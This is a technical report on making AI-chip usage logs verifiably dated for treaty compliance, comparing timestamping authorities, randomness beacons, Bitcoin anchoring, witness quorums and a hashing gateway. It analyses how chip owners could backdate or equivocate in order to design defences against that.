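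Suppose the authority issued certificate 800 at 23:01 on 20 May and certificate 801 at 23:03. On 10 June, it wants to insert one dated 23:02 on 20 May. The next certificate's link would have to include the new log head, but customer 801 already has a certificate that links to customer 800's hash. The verifier can ask customer 801 for that certificate and see that nothing came between the two. To make a new record fit the existing links, the authority would have to find a hash collision.

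Linking also prevents forward-dating. A certificate dated 20 July has to include the hash from the request just before it, and on 1 July the authority does not yet have that hash. Even a fully cooperative authority therefore could not supply July's linked tokens in advance in the example of the month of idle entries.

Haber and Stornetta identified one remaining attack, in which a forger prepares a chain of false certificates with accomplices posing as the customers. The chain has to be longer than the verifier is willing to check. The scheme also depends on customers keeping their certificates. Linking each request to the next k requests, instead of only the next one, lets any of k customers confirm it.

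Bayer and colleagues made false chains much harder to build by combining all the hashes from one period in a Merkle tree and publishing its root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries around the world keep the newspaper on microfilm. A false chain for 20 May would have to lead to the root in that day's newspaper. The authority cannot build such a chain on 10 June, because the root depends only on hashes it had received before printing. Independent witnesses or a blockchain can take the newspaper's place.

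The authority can still lie about times between one published root and the next. If it publishes a root every midnight, it could stamp an evening record with a time from that morning. But it could not backdate a run from 1 June to 31 May, because the root for 31 May would already be public. So for a rule that starts on a particular date, publishing a root just as the rule takes effect matters more than publishing often at other times.

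A linked timestamp with a published root also remains reliable after its signatures can be forged. Haber and Stornetta remark that the limits their scheme places on time do not depend on digital signatures. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, they write that the scheme depends on the hash functions and reliable access to certain hash values. Even if a quantum computer could forge every token from 2026, it could not change a root printed in a newspaper that year. Ordinary RFC 3161 tokens lack such links, although Gondrom and colleagues refer to a 2004 ISO standard for tokens that have them.

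### Requiring tokens from several authorities

A simpler method is to have more than one authority stamp the log head, as Adams and colleagues suggest in case somebody steals an authority's key. As with Roughtime servers, the verifier can use the latest time, which is safe if at least one authority is honest and has kept its key secure. Nobody has to publish anything, and the verifier can check the tokens without contacting other customers.

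If the verifier requires tokens from all three authorities, one authority's failure can leave an honest owner without a full set. The verifier can allow for this by accepting any two of the three, but a dishonest owner then needs only two dishonest authorities to backdate a record and can leave out the honest one's token.

The choice of authorities matters more than their number. A verifier who required a token from an authority it ran itself would have little reason to worry about backdating. But the owner might worry that this authority would stamp a request from 31 May as 2 June to make a legal run look illegal. A second token from an authority the owner trusts would contradict the false date. If two states distrust each other, using one authority on each side would give both some protection, though conflicting tokens would not show which side had lied.

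Haber and Stornetta's second solution prevents the owner from choosing who signs. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short input into a long, unpredictable output, and the output determines which k people in a public directory must sign. The owner needs dated signatures from all of them. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would cheat, an owner would have to try about (1/ε)^k different documents to find one whose hash leads only to cheaters.

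With k = 20 and a tenth of the directory dishonest, this takes about 10²⁰ attempts. If half are dishonest, it takes only about a million, which is easy for an owner who has the chip's signing key and can change a meaningless value in the entry before each attempt. A larger k restores the protection. With k = 500, it would take about 10²³ attempts even if 90% of the directory were dishonest. The scheme therefore needs a large pool of signers who respond promptly, and it is of little use with a handful of professional authorities.

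### Rules for authorities in the European Union

EU law regulates timestamping authorities to guard against dishonest ones. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, creates a category of "qualified" electronic timestamps. A court must presume that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data has not changed. A court cannot reject other electronic timestamps merely because they are not qualified, but the presumption does not cover them.

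The presumption covers the time in the token, not the time in the log entry. If an authority had signed a false date of 20 May, the presumption would favour the owner, and the verifier would have to rebut it. A treaty partner outside the EU would not have to accept the presumption.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) changed the detailed rules for how providers of qualified timestamps bind the time to the data and establish the accuracy of their time sources. It adapts a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), *Policy and Security Requirements for Trust Service Providers issuing Time-Stamps* (2025). According to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian website about EU law, only services that comply with the designated standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements.

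*Time Requirements*, documentation from the software company Keyfactor, quotes ETSI's rules for clocks. An authority must detect when the time it would put in a token drifts or jumps away from UTC, the international time standard. It must also keep its clock synchronised through leap seconds, and log every calibration and every loss of synchronisation. A companion ETSI standard from 2016 requires the accuracy field, so the verifier always has a figure to add to the generation time. An accuracy of one second would be ample for dating a chip's work.

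Commercial software can enforce limits on clock error automatically. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority overview* says that the company's service stops issuing tokens when its clock error passes a set threshold, and replies that the time is unavailable until the clock is synchronized again. These measures guard against accidents, but an operator could bypass the software to backdate a token and would be relying on auditors not to notice.

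### Why Sigstore stopped relying on its own log for the time

A public log is not enough to date its own entries, as Sigstore's experience shows. Developers who use Sigstore sign their software with a certificate that expires after ten minutes. Anyone who checks the software a year later needs to know that it was signed within those ten minutes. Sigstore originally took the signing time from Rekor, its public log of signatures.

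Sigstore's *Timestamps* gives two reasons to distrust the time that Rekor records for a log entry. The time comes from Rekor's internal clock, which outsiders cannot check. It is also not part of the data that Rekor hashes into its append-only structure, so someone who controls the log could change it without detection.

Version 2 of the Rekor log, announced in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (October 2025), no longer returns signed times, so Sigstore's clients get an RFC 3161 token from a separate timestamping authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that blocks signing to the new log unless the user has set up such an authority, because the result would otherwise have no trusted time.

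Sigstore argues that separate timestamping authorities also spread trust across organisations, since anyone can run one and a group of developers can require timestamps from its own. But the default settings list sigstore.dev as the operator of both the log and the authority, so a single organisation could still falsify a date. Anyone verifying chip logs would need to specify authorities that neither the chips' owner nor the log's operator controls.

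Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 of Rekor as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, because version 2 would break existing client programs. Users of version 1 can still add a token from an outside authority. A public log that collected the log heads of AI chips could have the same flaw as version 1 if its operator stored the arrival times outside the hashed entries.

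## How do public random numbers show that a record was not written in advance?

Ordinary timestamp tokens do not stop forward-dating, because an owner can write entries weeks early and get genuine tokens for them later. Including a fresh random number from a public beacon in each entry prevents this, because the owner cannot know the number before it is published.

### The pre-written idle log

Suppose an owner has promised to keep a chip idle through July but wants to use it for a secret run that month. Without pulses, the owner could cheat as follows:

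1. On 1 July, the owner leaves the chip idle and runs its clock ahead. The chip signs an idle entry for every hour that its clock counts, 744 in all, until the clock shows 1 August.
2. The owner saves these entries and starts the secret run. The chip logs the work but dates it August.
3. Through July, the owner gets a token for one idle entry every hour and sends both to the verifier.

Every signature, hash link and token is genuine. In August the verifier will expect the next entries in the chain, which show the secret run. The owner could claim that the chip broke on 31 July or, if the promise covered only July, present the run as work done in August.

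Now suppose that every entry must contain a pulse released in the ten minutes before the entry's stated time. To write the entry for 14:00 on 20 July on 1 July, the chip needs a pulse that will not exist for another 19 days. A made-up pulse will not match the beacon's archive, and the verifier will see that a pulse from 1 July is 19 days too old. The owner could wait until 20 July and give the chip the right pulse, but by then the chip will be busy with the secret run and its meters will record the work.

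This depends on the meters and the signing key being secure, because an owner with the key could write false idle entries during the run.

### What a beacon has to provide

Bonneau's *Bitcoin as a source of verifiable public randomness* defines a beacon as a source of random values that anybody can sample after time t but nobody can predict before t. Someone who learns a beacon value a day early can write a log entry containing it a day early, so the value's usefulness for dating a log depends on how far ahead anyone could know it.

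A usage log also needs a beacon with a fixed schedule, so that the verifier knows which pulses were available at the time recorded in an entry. Pulses need signatures because they reach the chip through the owner's network. The beacon also needs a permanent public archive, since the verifier may read the log years later. An operator who could rewrite that archive could insert values that a dishonest owner had made up.

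### The NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a prototype beacon in September 2013. It publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, describe how the current version makes a pulse:

1. The beacon hashes together the output of at least two hardware random number generators. It keeps the result secret for use in the next pulse and publishes only its hash.
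2. It reveals the secret value from the previous round, which anyone can check against the hash published a minute earlier.
3. It adds the time and the output values of several earlier pulses, including the previous one and the first of the hour, day, month and year.
4. It signs all of this, then hashes everything, including the signature, to get the pulse's output value. This is the number that a chip would put in its log.

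The output values form a hash chain, so anyone who saved a later pulse could expose a change to an earlier one. The links to the first pulse of each hour, day, month and year make this quick to check. Connecting two pulses that are 50 years apart takes fewer than 200 pulses instead of about 26 million.

Outsiders can check the signatures and links, but not when the beacon generated its numbers. Kelsey and colleagues list five "promises" that users have to take on trust. The two that matter most for dating a log are that the beacon will not release a pulse before the time written in it, and that it will not generate the random numbers far in advance. A dishonest operator could break both by computing July's pulses on 1 July and giving them to a chip's owner.

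An attacker could also do this without the operator's help. Kelsey and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker speeds up the beacon's clock, so that it produces a day's pulses in an hour. If the attacker also controls the database, they can hold the pulses back and release each one on schedule, so users will notice nothing.

As an optional defence, the design lets pulses include an outside value that the beacon's operator cannot predict, such as lottery results or the output of another beacon. Nobody can compute the later pulses until that value is known. If the beacon added a new value every day, even a dishonest operator could know pulses only about a day ahead. That would prevent anyone from writing a month-long idle log in advance, but it would not prove the hour of an entry.

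A single operator can also go offline. During a US government shutdown, the NIST beacon published nothing from 26 December 2018 to 28 January 2019. For almost 33 days, a chip that relied on it could have proved only that its new records were written after the last value published on 26 December. When NIST last updated the beacon's page, in February 2025, it still called the service a beta version and "work in progress".

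### drand

drand spreads the work over a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. Cloudflare, whose documentation covers the system, describes it as linked servers that jointly produce random values at fixed intervals. It uses threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of members to take part:

1. The servers jointly create a signing key. Each gets a share of it, and none ever holds the whole key.
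2. In each round, every server signs a message with its share.
3. Once enough servers have done so, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a full one and check it against the group's public key.
4. The hash of that signature is the random value.

The full signature is the same whichever servers contribute, so no member can influence the result and a few can be offline. Quicknet, the main network for frequent pulses, runs a round every three seconds. It launched on 23 August 2023 (Romailler, 2023, *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*).

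In quicknet, the message that members sign for each round depends only on the round's number. This lets people encrypt a file so that it can't be opened until a chosen future round comes out. But enough members acting together could also sign any future round today. For the idle log, they would need only 744 values, one for each hour of July. Older drand networks included the previous round's signature in the message, which would force colluding members to compute the rounds in order but would not stop them.

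Such collusion would leave no trace, because a signature made three weeks early is identical to one made on time. The threshold for signing is typically just over half the members. According to drand (2023), quicknet's predecessor, fastnet, had 21 servers and needed 11 to sign, and the League planned to reduce this to 8 out of 14. Members regularly replace their key shares, so a thief cannot combine a share stolen this year with one stolen next year. But the group's public key stays the same, so old shares that members failed to delete would still work together.

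a16z crypto's *Public randomness and randomness beacons*, an article from an investment firm, treats it as an open question when relying on an honest majority is acceptable. For a treaty, it would depend on who the members were. If most of them were in one country, its government might be able to force them to cooperate.

drand appears to be the most reliable of these services. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed no outages in the 90 days to 28 February 2026, and League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* includes plans to run the service through the end of 2026. But individual networks can close. In July 2023 the League decided to shut down fastnet that December, because its signature method did not comply with the relevant standard. A chip that could check only fastnet's signatures would have had to be updated within five months.

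### CURBy

The University of Colorado Randomness Beacon, CURBy, gets its randomness from quantum physics. A laboratory at NIST creates pairs of entangled photons, whose measured properties are correlated even when the photons are far apart. It sends one photon from each pair to each of two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station chooses at random between two measurements and records its result before information about the other station's choice could reach it, even at the speed of light. The correlations between the two stations' results are stronger than any results fixed in advance could produce, so nobody could have known the results beforehand.

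Kavuri and colleagues describe how the university turns these measurements into a pulse:

1. The university publishes a request that states how it will analyse the data.
2. NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute, sends the data to the university and publishes a hash of it.
3. The university checks that the data contains enough randomness and publicly commits to using a future drand pulse.
4. When that pulse comes out, the university uses it to distil the data into 512 almost perfectly random bits.

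Each party records its steps in Twine's linked hash chains, so anyone can later check the order of events and repeat the calculation.

NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* explains that quantum experiments of this kind give assurance to the people who run them. An outside verifier cannot tell whether the published data came from photons or from a computer program. Splitting the work between separate parties helps the verifier more, because anyone preparing July's pulses on 1 July would have to fake the photon data and also get drand's future values.

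CURBy is less suitable than the other beacons for frequent log entries because it has no fixed schedule. In its first 40 days, it completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or about 186 pulses a day. Most pulses took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. The detectors need to be recycled daily, which leaves a gap of about seven hours. A companion beacon, CURBy-RNG, fills the gap with a conventional pulse every 60 seconds and mixes in the quantum results when available. CU Boulder's *Team uses quantum mechanics to make a factory for random number generators* (2025) reports that CURBy publishes its numbers on a public website.

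### Bitcoin block hashes

Bitcoin produces unpredictable values without a beacon operator. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to its public ledger, and the first to find a block with a sufficiently small hash wins. This takes about ten minutes on average. Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder (2015), in *On Bitcoin as a public randomness source*, calculated that each block contained at least 68 bits of min-entropy, so even the best guess at its hash had at most a 1 in 3 × 10²⁰ chance of being right.

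Miners can influence the hashes by discarding a new block whose hash they dislike and giving up the reward, and an outsider can pay them to do this. Bonneau and colleagues argued that any such attack would also be an attack on Bitcoin, so its cost could be estimated. However, Pierrot and Wesolowski (2016) showed in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy* that an attacker could manipulate the values even with limited computing power and money.

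This disagreement matters for lotteries, where discarding a few blocks can change who wins, but much less for dating a log, because discarding blocks does not help anyone learn a future block's hash. A miner could keep a new block secret, but usually only for minutes, since the block becomes worthless if other miners extend the chain without it. Each block contains the previous block's hash, so to know the hash for 20 July on 1 July, a miner would have to build about 2,700 blocks in secret and then get the whole network to accept them.

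Although a block's hash is unpredictable, its timestamp is imprecise because miners set it themselves and the network accepts times up to two hours ahead. To be safe, a verifier would subtract two hours from the block's stated time to get the earliest time the record could have been written.

| Source | Time between pulses | Who could know July's pulses on 1 July? | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
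| NIST beacon | 60 seconds | The operator, unless the pulses include outside values | Online as a beta service, February 2025 |
| drand quicknet | 3 seconds | Enough members acting together | No outages in the 90 days to 28 February 2026 |
| CURBy (quantum) | Usually 3.5 to 5.5 minutes, with a daily gap of about 7 hours | Somebody who could fake NIST's data and knew drand's future values | Announced as live, June 2025 |
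| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes on average | Nobody, without outpacing the other miners | Running |

### Combining several beacons

A chip can protect against one dishonest beacon by including pulses from several beacons in an entry. Suppose an entry contains pulses from three beacons, released at 14:55:10, 14:59:00 and 14:59:57. If at least one of the beacons is honest, nobody could have written the entry before 14:55:10. In general, the earliest release time is the safe lower bound on when the entry was written.

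Kelsey and colleagues describe a more complicated procedure for combining beacons, in which each operator commits to part of its value a minute in advance. This stops an operator from waiting to see the other values and then choosing its own to produce a convenient result. A lottery needs this protection, but a log does not, because it can list the pulses side by side and each pulse has to match its own beacon's archive.

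Combining beacons works only if they are independent, and the NIST beacon and CURBy overlap. NIST runs its own beacon and the photon experiment behind CURBy, which also depends on drand. A state that distrusted the US government would gain little from combining the two. Two rival states could instead each run a beacon and require pulses from both. Kelsey and colleagues mention projects in Chile and Brazil to build beacons compatible with NIST's.

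Using more beacons also means more outages. If the rules had required a NIST pulse in every entry, no owner could have complied during the shutdown. Accepting any two pulses out of three would weaken the protection, as it does with tokens. A safer rule would require a pulse from every beacon that was working at the time, and the verifier can check the public archives to see which ones were. The archives would not show a failure in the owner's network.

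Adding beacons does not prevent backdating, since an owner can copy old pulses from three archives as easily as from one.

### What happens if the owner withholds or alters pulses?

Withholding pulses from a chip does not help someone pass off a log written in advance to show the chip as idle. If the chip receives no pulses after 1 July, all its later entries will contain a pulse from 1 July, and the verifier cannot rule out that the chip wrote them that day. Even if a network failure was the cause, the verifier could not accept these entries as evidence that the chip was idle and would have to seek other evidence, such as from an inspection.

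The chip can log a pulse without checking its signature, because the verifier can check it later using the archive and an ordinary computer. If the owner supplies a false pulse, the entry fails that check. The chip has to check the signature itself only if it acts on the pulse, for example by working only when it has a recent one or by moving its clock forward to the time of the latest pulse.

It could be awkward for the chip to check the signatures. NIST's pulses use RSA, a common signature method, but the format is poorly documented. *NIST Randomness Beacon Signature Verification*, an unofficial guide, reports working out the exact format by reverse engineering. It puts a 4-byte length before each text field, whereas the published draft by Kelsey and colleagues specifies 8 bytes. If the guide is right, a chip built to that draft would reject every genuine pulse. drand's signatures use pairings,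 a newer kind of mathematics that security hardware rarely supports.

### Where the pulse goes in the entry

The pulse has to be part of the data that the chip signs. In simplified form, an entry would be

signature = Sign(key, H(chip number, entry number, work done, time, pulse, hash of previous entry)).

Changing the pulse afterwards would invalidate the signature. If the pulse were only attached to a finished entry, the owner could write the idle entries on 1 July and add the right pulse to each one when that pulse was published.

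Signing an old entry again with a new pulse does not show when the entry was written. Suppose the chip signs an entry on 1 July saying it was idle and, on 20 July, signs a statement containing that entry's hash and the day's pulse. The statement must date from 20 July or later, but the entry inside it could be much older. The chip should therefore receive the pulse first, then read its meters and sign both together. If it read the meters first, the owner could delay the pulse and make an old reading look new.

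The chip also must not use the same key to sign arbitrary data from the host computer. Otherwise the owner could bypass the meters by asking it to sign a fake idle entry with a fresh pulse. TPMs guard against this by starting their own statements with a fixed marker and refusing to sign outside data that begins with that marker.

### Private nonces from the verifier

A verifier could send each chip a secret nonce to include in its next entry instead of relying on a public beacon. If the verifier recorded when the reply arrived, it would also know the latest time the entry could have been written, which a beacon pulse does not establish.

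A verifier that sends its own nonces has to be in contact with every chip at the right time. With hourly entries, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 240,000 nonces a day, whereas all the chips could share 24 pulses from a public beacon. The verifier could send the same nonce to every chip, but it would then be running a small beacon of its own.

Private nonces are also less convincing to third parties. Suppose a regulator tells a treaty partner that it sent a nonce on 20 July. The partner cannot check this, and the regulator might have given the number to a favoured company on 1 July. To address this, the regulator could make each nonce by hashing the latest public pulse with a secret random value, then reveal the secret value later. The partner could then confirm that the nonce did not exist before the pulse came out, and the owner still could not have obtained the nonce without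 the regulator's help.

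## How can logs be anchored with outside parties that distrust each other?

Beacon pulses do not prevent backdating, so the owner also has to send evidence of each entry to a party the owner does not control. In anchoring, the owner sends a log head to an outside party at fixed intervals, and that party records when it arrived. The outside party could be a timestamping authority, a public ledger or a rival government.

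### One root for a whole data centre

If a data centre with 100,000 chips anchored each log separately every hour, it would need 876 million timestamp tokens a year. A Merkle tree reduces this to one token an hour:

1. On the hour, every chip signs an entry and passes its new log head to a collecting computer.
2. The computer builds the tree from the log heads and sends its 32-byte root to a timestamping authority, which returns a token.
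3. The computer saves the log heads so that it can later prove that any one of them was in the tree.

A tree for 100,000 chips needs 17 levels of pairing, because 16 levels hold only 65,536 log heads and 17 hold 131,072. The proof for one chip contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 544 bytes in total. Hourly anchoring takes 8,760 tokens a year, however many chips there are. The log heads take up 3.2 megabytes an hour, or about 28 gigabytes a year, and the owner can compute proofs from them on demand.

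If a root fails to reach the outside parties, however, all 100,000 chips must rely on the next root for their latest bound. The collecting computer also belongs to the owner, who can leave a chip's log head out of the tree. The verifier can catch this if every chip has a fixed place in the tree. Chip 0417 would always be in place 417, and an empty place would mean the chip had not reported.

### Keeping several versions of a log

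Suppose an owner has chip 0417's signing key and expects to need an unlicensed run in June, but does not yet know its size. On 20 May the owner writes several versions of the log, each showing a run of a different size that day, plus one showing the chip idle, and gets them all stamped that evening. After the real run on 10 June, the owner shows the verifier whichever version fits best.

An owner can equivocate by timestamping several versions of the same log. Every token is genuine, because a token proves that a log head existed but not that it was the only one. Adding versions takes almost no extra work, since the owner can put 131,072 of them into a 17-level hash tree and get one token for the root.

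A chip that works as designed signs only one entry numbered 5,212. To produce a second, conflicting entry with that number, the owner needs the signing key, control of the firmware, or a way to restore the chip's memory to an earlier state.

### Registered streams and consistency proofs

The verifier can limit the owner to one version of each chip's log by accepting only anchors from a stream that the owner registered before the rule took effect. The registration would list every chip and its place in the tree, which is a path of left and right turns down from the root. Chip 417's path is its number in binary, 00000000110100001, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Each root contains at most one version of each chip's log, because two different log heads cannot sit at the end of the same path under the same root unless somebody finds a hash collision. When the verifier audits chip 417, the chip's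 hash chain must pass through every log head anchored in that place.

The owner could still make two different roots for the same hour. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system that exposed WoSign's false dates, has the same problem. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes logs that anyone can audit, so the public can check both the companies that run the logs and those that issue certificates. Each log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that a newer version only added entries to an older one.

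Suppose a log contains four hourly roots, and X is the hash at the top of its tree. After four more hours, the top hash is H(X, Y), where Y is the hash that covers the four new roots. The owner supplies Y as a consistency proof, and anyone who kept X can hash X and Y together and compare the result with the new top hash. If they match, nobody has changed the first four roots. Logs of other sizes need more hashes, but even after a year of hourly roots, a proof contains only about 14 hashes.

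Such a proof connects two versions that the same person has seen. An owner with two streams can supply valid proofs within each, as long as nobody sees both. An outside party therefore has to remember the latest version.

### What a witness checks

A witness is an independent party that does this remembering and countersigns each new version of a log. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, sets out the exchange:

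1. The log's operator sends a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's current size and top hash. With it go the size of the last version the witness signed and a consistency proof from that version to the new one.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against the keys it has on file for that log.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses to sign and returns the size it has.
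4. It checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the top hash must be the same as before.
5. It saves the new version and returns its own signature with the current time.

The witness must compare and save in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if it handled two requests at once, it could save the larger version and then overwrite it with the smaller one. It would then have no record of the newest entries and might sign a different continuation.

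According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion specification, a witness's signature means that the signed version of the log was the largest consistent one the witness had seen at the stated time. The signature also shows that this version existed by then, though the format has no field for the accuracy of the witness's clock. The specification recommends a signature type that resists quantum computers for new systems. Each such signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type, so hourly signatures from five witnesses would add about 106 megabytes a year.

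Certificate Transparency publishes its entries, and an AI company would not accept that for its usage records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes keeping the log private and sending only checkpoints to witnesses. It is an individual draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard. The log's owner promises a maximum interval between checkpoints, so a missing checkpoint is a warning. Entries added after the last witnessed checkpoint count as unwitnessed, and a witness that the owner runs does not count.

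Mih also distinguishes witnesses that check consistency from those that only record a time. An ordinary timestamping authority only records a time, so its tokens cannot rule out a second version of the log. A witness that checks consistency must treat a failed check as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. An honest owner who restores the log from yesterday's backup after a disk failure and continues from there would therefore appear to have tampered with it, because the result looks exactly like a fork. To avoid this, owners would need to keep several live copies of their logs.

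Registering a stream does not prove that it is the only one. Mih concedes that a log cannot show that its operator has no other log, and leaves other mechanisms to tie each log to an accountable party. For AI chips, the manufacturer could record each chip's key before selling it, and the verifier could then require every chip sold to appear in a registered tree.

### How many witnesses have to sign

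A single witness can be dishonest, so the verifier should require signatures from several. Suppose there are five witnesses, one of them dishonest, and the verifier requires signatures from any three. The owner can show one version of the log to two honest witnesses and another version to the other two. The dishonest witness signs both, so each version has the three signatures it needs.

If the rule asks for four signatures, this no longer works. Any two groups of four out of five have at least three members in common, at least two of whom are honest, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting versions. In general, two groups of q witnesses out of n have at least 2q − n members in common. If up to f witnesses are dishonest, the owner cannot get two versions signed as long as

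2q − n > f.

The witnesses must also be independent of one another. Different people hold the small devices that make up the ArmoredWitness network, but transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for the whole network. The network therefore counts as a single party when counting dishonest witnesses. In 2026, transparency.dev listed test witnesses run by the same team, with a production version still in preparation.

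The witness protocol also does not yet define how someone monitoring a log can ask a witness for the newest checkpoint it has signed. A verifier would need this, because an owner who supplies all the checkpoints can hold back the latest ones. A treaty could require witnesses to publish every checkpoint they sign.

### Anchoring in Bitcoin

A public blockchain can replace the witnesses or the timestamping authority. OpenTimestamps, a free service that Peter Todd launched in 2016, anchors hashes in Bitcoin's ledger. The owner's software combines the log's root with a random number, hashes the result and sends it to several "calendar" servers. Each server gathers hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and puts that tree's root into a Bitcoin transaction. Once a block includes the transaction, the owner downloads the hashes that link the log's root to the block.

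Until then the proof is incomplete. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, but the calendars save on fees by waiting for more hashes, so the process often takes a few hours. The date is also imprecise, because the network's rules only require a block's stated time to be later than the median of the previous 11 blocks' times, which is normally about an hour earlier. A miner could therefore date a block roughly an hour too early, so a verifier should add a couple of hours to the stated time to get the latest time the block could have been mined.

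Nobody has to trust the calendar servers with the date, because the worst they can do is fail to submit a hash. An owner who tried on 10 June to backdate a root in the ledger to 20 May would have to redo about 3,000 blocks and then overtake the rest of the network. *Timed signatures and zero knowledge proofs* (2020) gives formal security proofs for timestamps that use a public ledger in this way, assuming the ledger behaves ideally.

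OpenTimestamps does not prevent equivocation, since anyone can submit as many hashes as they like. An owner can prevent it by making the Bitcoin transactions directly and having each one spend a coin from the previous one. A coin can be spent only once, so each anchor can have only one successor. The owner must then pay a fee for each anchor instead of sharing one, which may make daily anchors more attractive than hourly ones.

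| Anchor | Time until the proof is complete | Accuracy of the date | Who could backdate? | Limits the owner to one version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp token | Seconds | About a second | The authority | No |
| Witness signatures | Seconds | That of the witnesses' clocks | Enough witnesses acting together | Yes |
| OpenTimestamps | Often a few hours | A couple of hours | Nobody, without outpacing the other miners | No |
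| Linked Bitcoin transactions | 10 minutes to an hour | A couple of hours | Nobody, without outpacing the other miners | Yes |

*Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* argues for a blockchain because an attacker who controls the network can block access to the honest witnesses, and a government can order the witnesses in its territory to comply. Government pressure is a serious concern for treaties. Blocking matters less for usage records, because an owner who blocks the honest witnesses won't get enough signatures.

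### When the two sides are rival states

Suppose state A has a data centre and state B wants to check its records. If a signature from either state is enough, A can backdate its own roots. If the rules require both signatures, A cannot backdate anything without B's help, but B can refuse to sign. B might sign every root until 30 May, ignore the next few, and later accuse A of having no proof that its last run came before 1 June.

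A can also refuse to send any roots. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can presume a violation when a party does not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That handles A's refusal, but B could exploit the presumption by ignoring roots that A did send, because an outsider cannot tell whether A never sent a root or B ignored it.

With only two parties, any rule that prevents both from cheating also lets either one block the process. Adding neutral witnesses solves this. Suppose states A and B and two neutral countries each have one witness, and the rule requires signatures from any three of the four. If B refuses to sign, A can use its own witness and the two neutral ones. If A's witness is willing to sign anything, A still can't get two conflicting versions of its log approved, because each version needs two honest signatures and there are only three honest witnesses,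 each of which will sign only one version.

The three signatures may carry different times, because A's witness might sign a time that is too early or B's witness might sign one that is too late. The verifier can use the middle time. If at most one witness lies, the middle time either comes from an honest witness or falls between the times of two honest witnesses. Using the latest time would protect B against backdating, but it would let B's witness make A's legal run appear to have happened after the deadline.

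If a rule requires signatures from q of n witnesses, it can survive f refusals only if n − q ≥ f, and it can stop f bad witnesses from getting two versions signed only if 2q − n > f. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f, so four witnesses can tolerate one bad one. If A secretly controlled a neutral witness as well as its own, the treaty would need seven witnesses and a threshold of five. States might struggle to agree on that many neutral parties, especially ones that neither side could pressure.

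If B does not sign the root within the hour, A can anchor it in Bitcoin's public ledger instead. This shows that the root existed by the time it was anchored, which is all A needs to establish the latest time it could have been created. It does not show that B refused to sign.

Refusing to sign does the most harm if the chips need the signature to keep working, because B could then shut down A's data centre by withholding it. For mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A simpler precaution is to let chips run and log without a countersignature, and to decide the consequences of a missing anchor separately.

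### A fibre that both sides can watch

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hardware that would avoid some of these disputes. A gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without processing it, would give the owner an identical copy.

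Both sides see each hash at almost the same moment, so each can timestamp it with its own clock. The owner can check that the fibre carries only correct hashes but cannot interfere with the verifier's branch. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, since a state that built the hardware could have hidden a backdoor in it.

The verifier can later pick any hash and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation to see whether it produces the same traffic. Checking 3,200 random hashes would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported one record in a thousand.

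The gateway dates only traffic, so it would have no record of a training run whose results stay inside the building. But the hourly root of the chips' logs could be sent out through the same gateway, which would give both sides a dated record of it. B could not erase A's copy by refusing to sign, and A could not produce a second version later because B would already have the hash of the first. However, these private records would be proof only to A and B. If A's clock showed 31 May and B's showed 1 June, a third state would have only their claims to go on.

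The owner runs a device that releases hashes on a regular schedule, so that the hashing hardware can't send the verifier secret signals by varying the gaps between them. This device gives the owner one chance to interfere with the timing, by holding hashes back. But late hashes would not help the owner backdate records, and the verifier's own hardware can monitor the device's output.

The design relies on physical monitoring to ensure that data enters and leaves only through the gateway. A hidden radio or an extra cable would defeat it. The owner must also store all the traffic for as long as the verifier might ask for it. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs answering customers' requests, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the data centre's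 cost. Hashing larger groups of packets together would considerably reduce the number of hashes. Hourly log roots, by comparison, take up 280 kilobytes a year.

Nobody has yet built the gateway, and Cankaya and colleagues say the setup still needs empirical validation. Financial regulators already rely on similar network taps and precise timestamps, so the individual parts are proven. The team's simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. The team expects that a few engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration.

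### Isolated sites and one-way links

An air-gapped data centre may still be able to use a one-way link, a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An outbound link suits anchoring because the token does not have to return to the chip. A relay computer outside the data centre can request the token and keep it for the verifier.

The sender cannot confirm that a root arrived, but each message can repeat all the roots from the past week, which takes only 5.4 kilobytes. The relay must also handle communication with the witnesses, because their protocol requires messages in both directions. It can build the consistency proofs from its list of roots without seeing the chips' logs.

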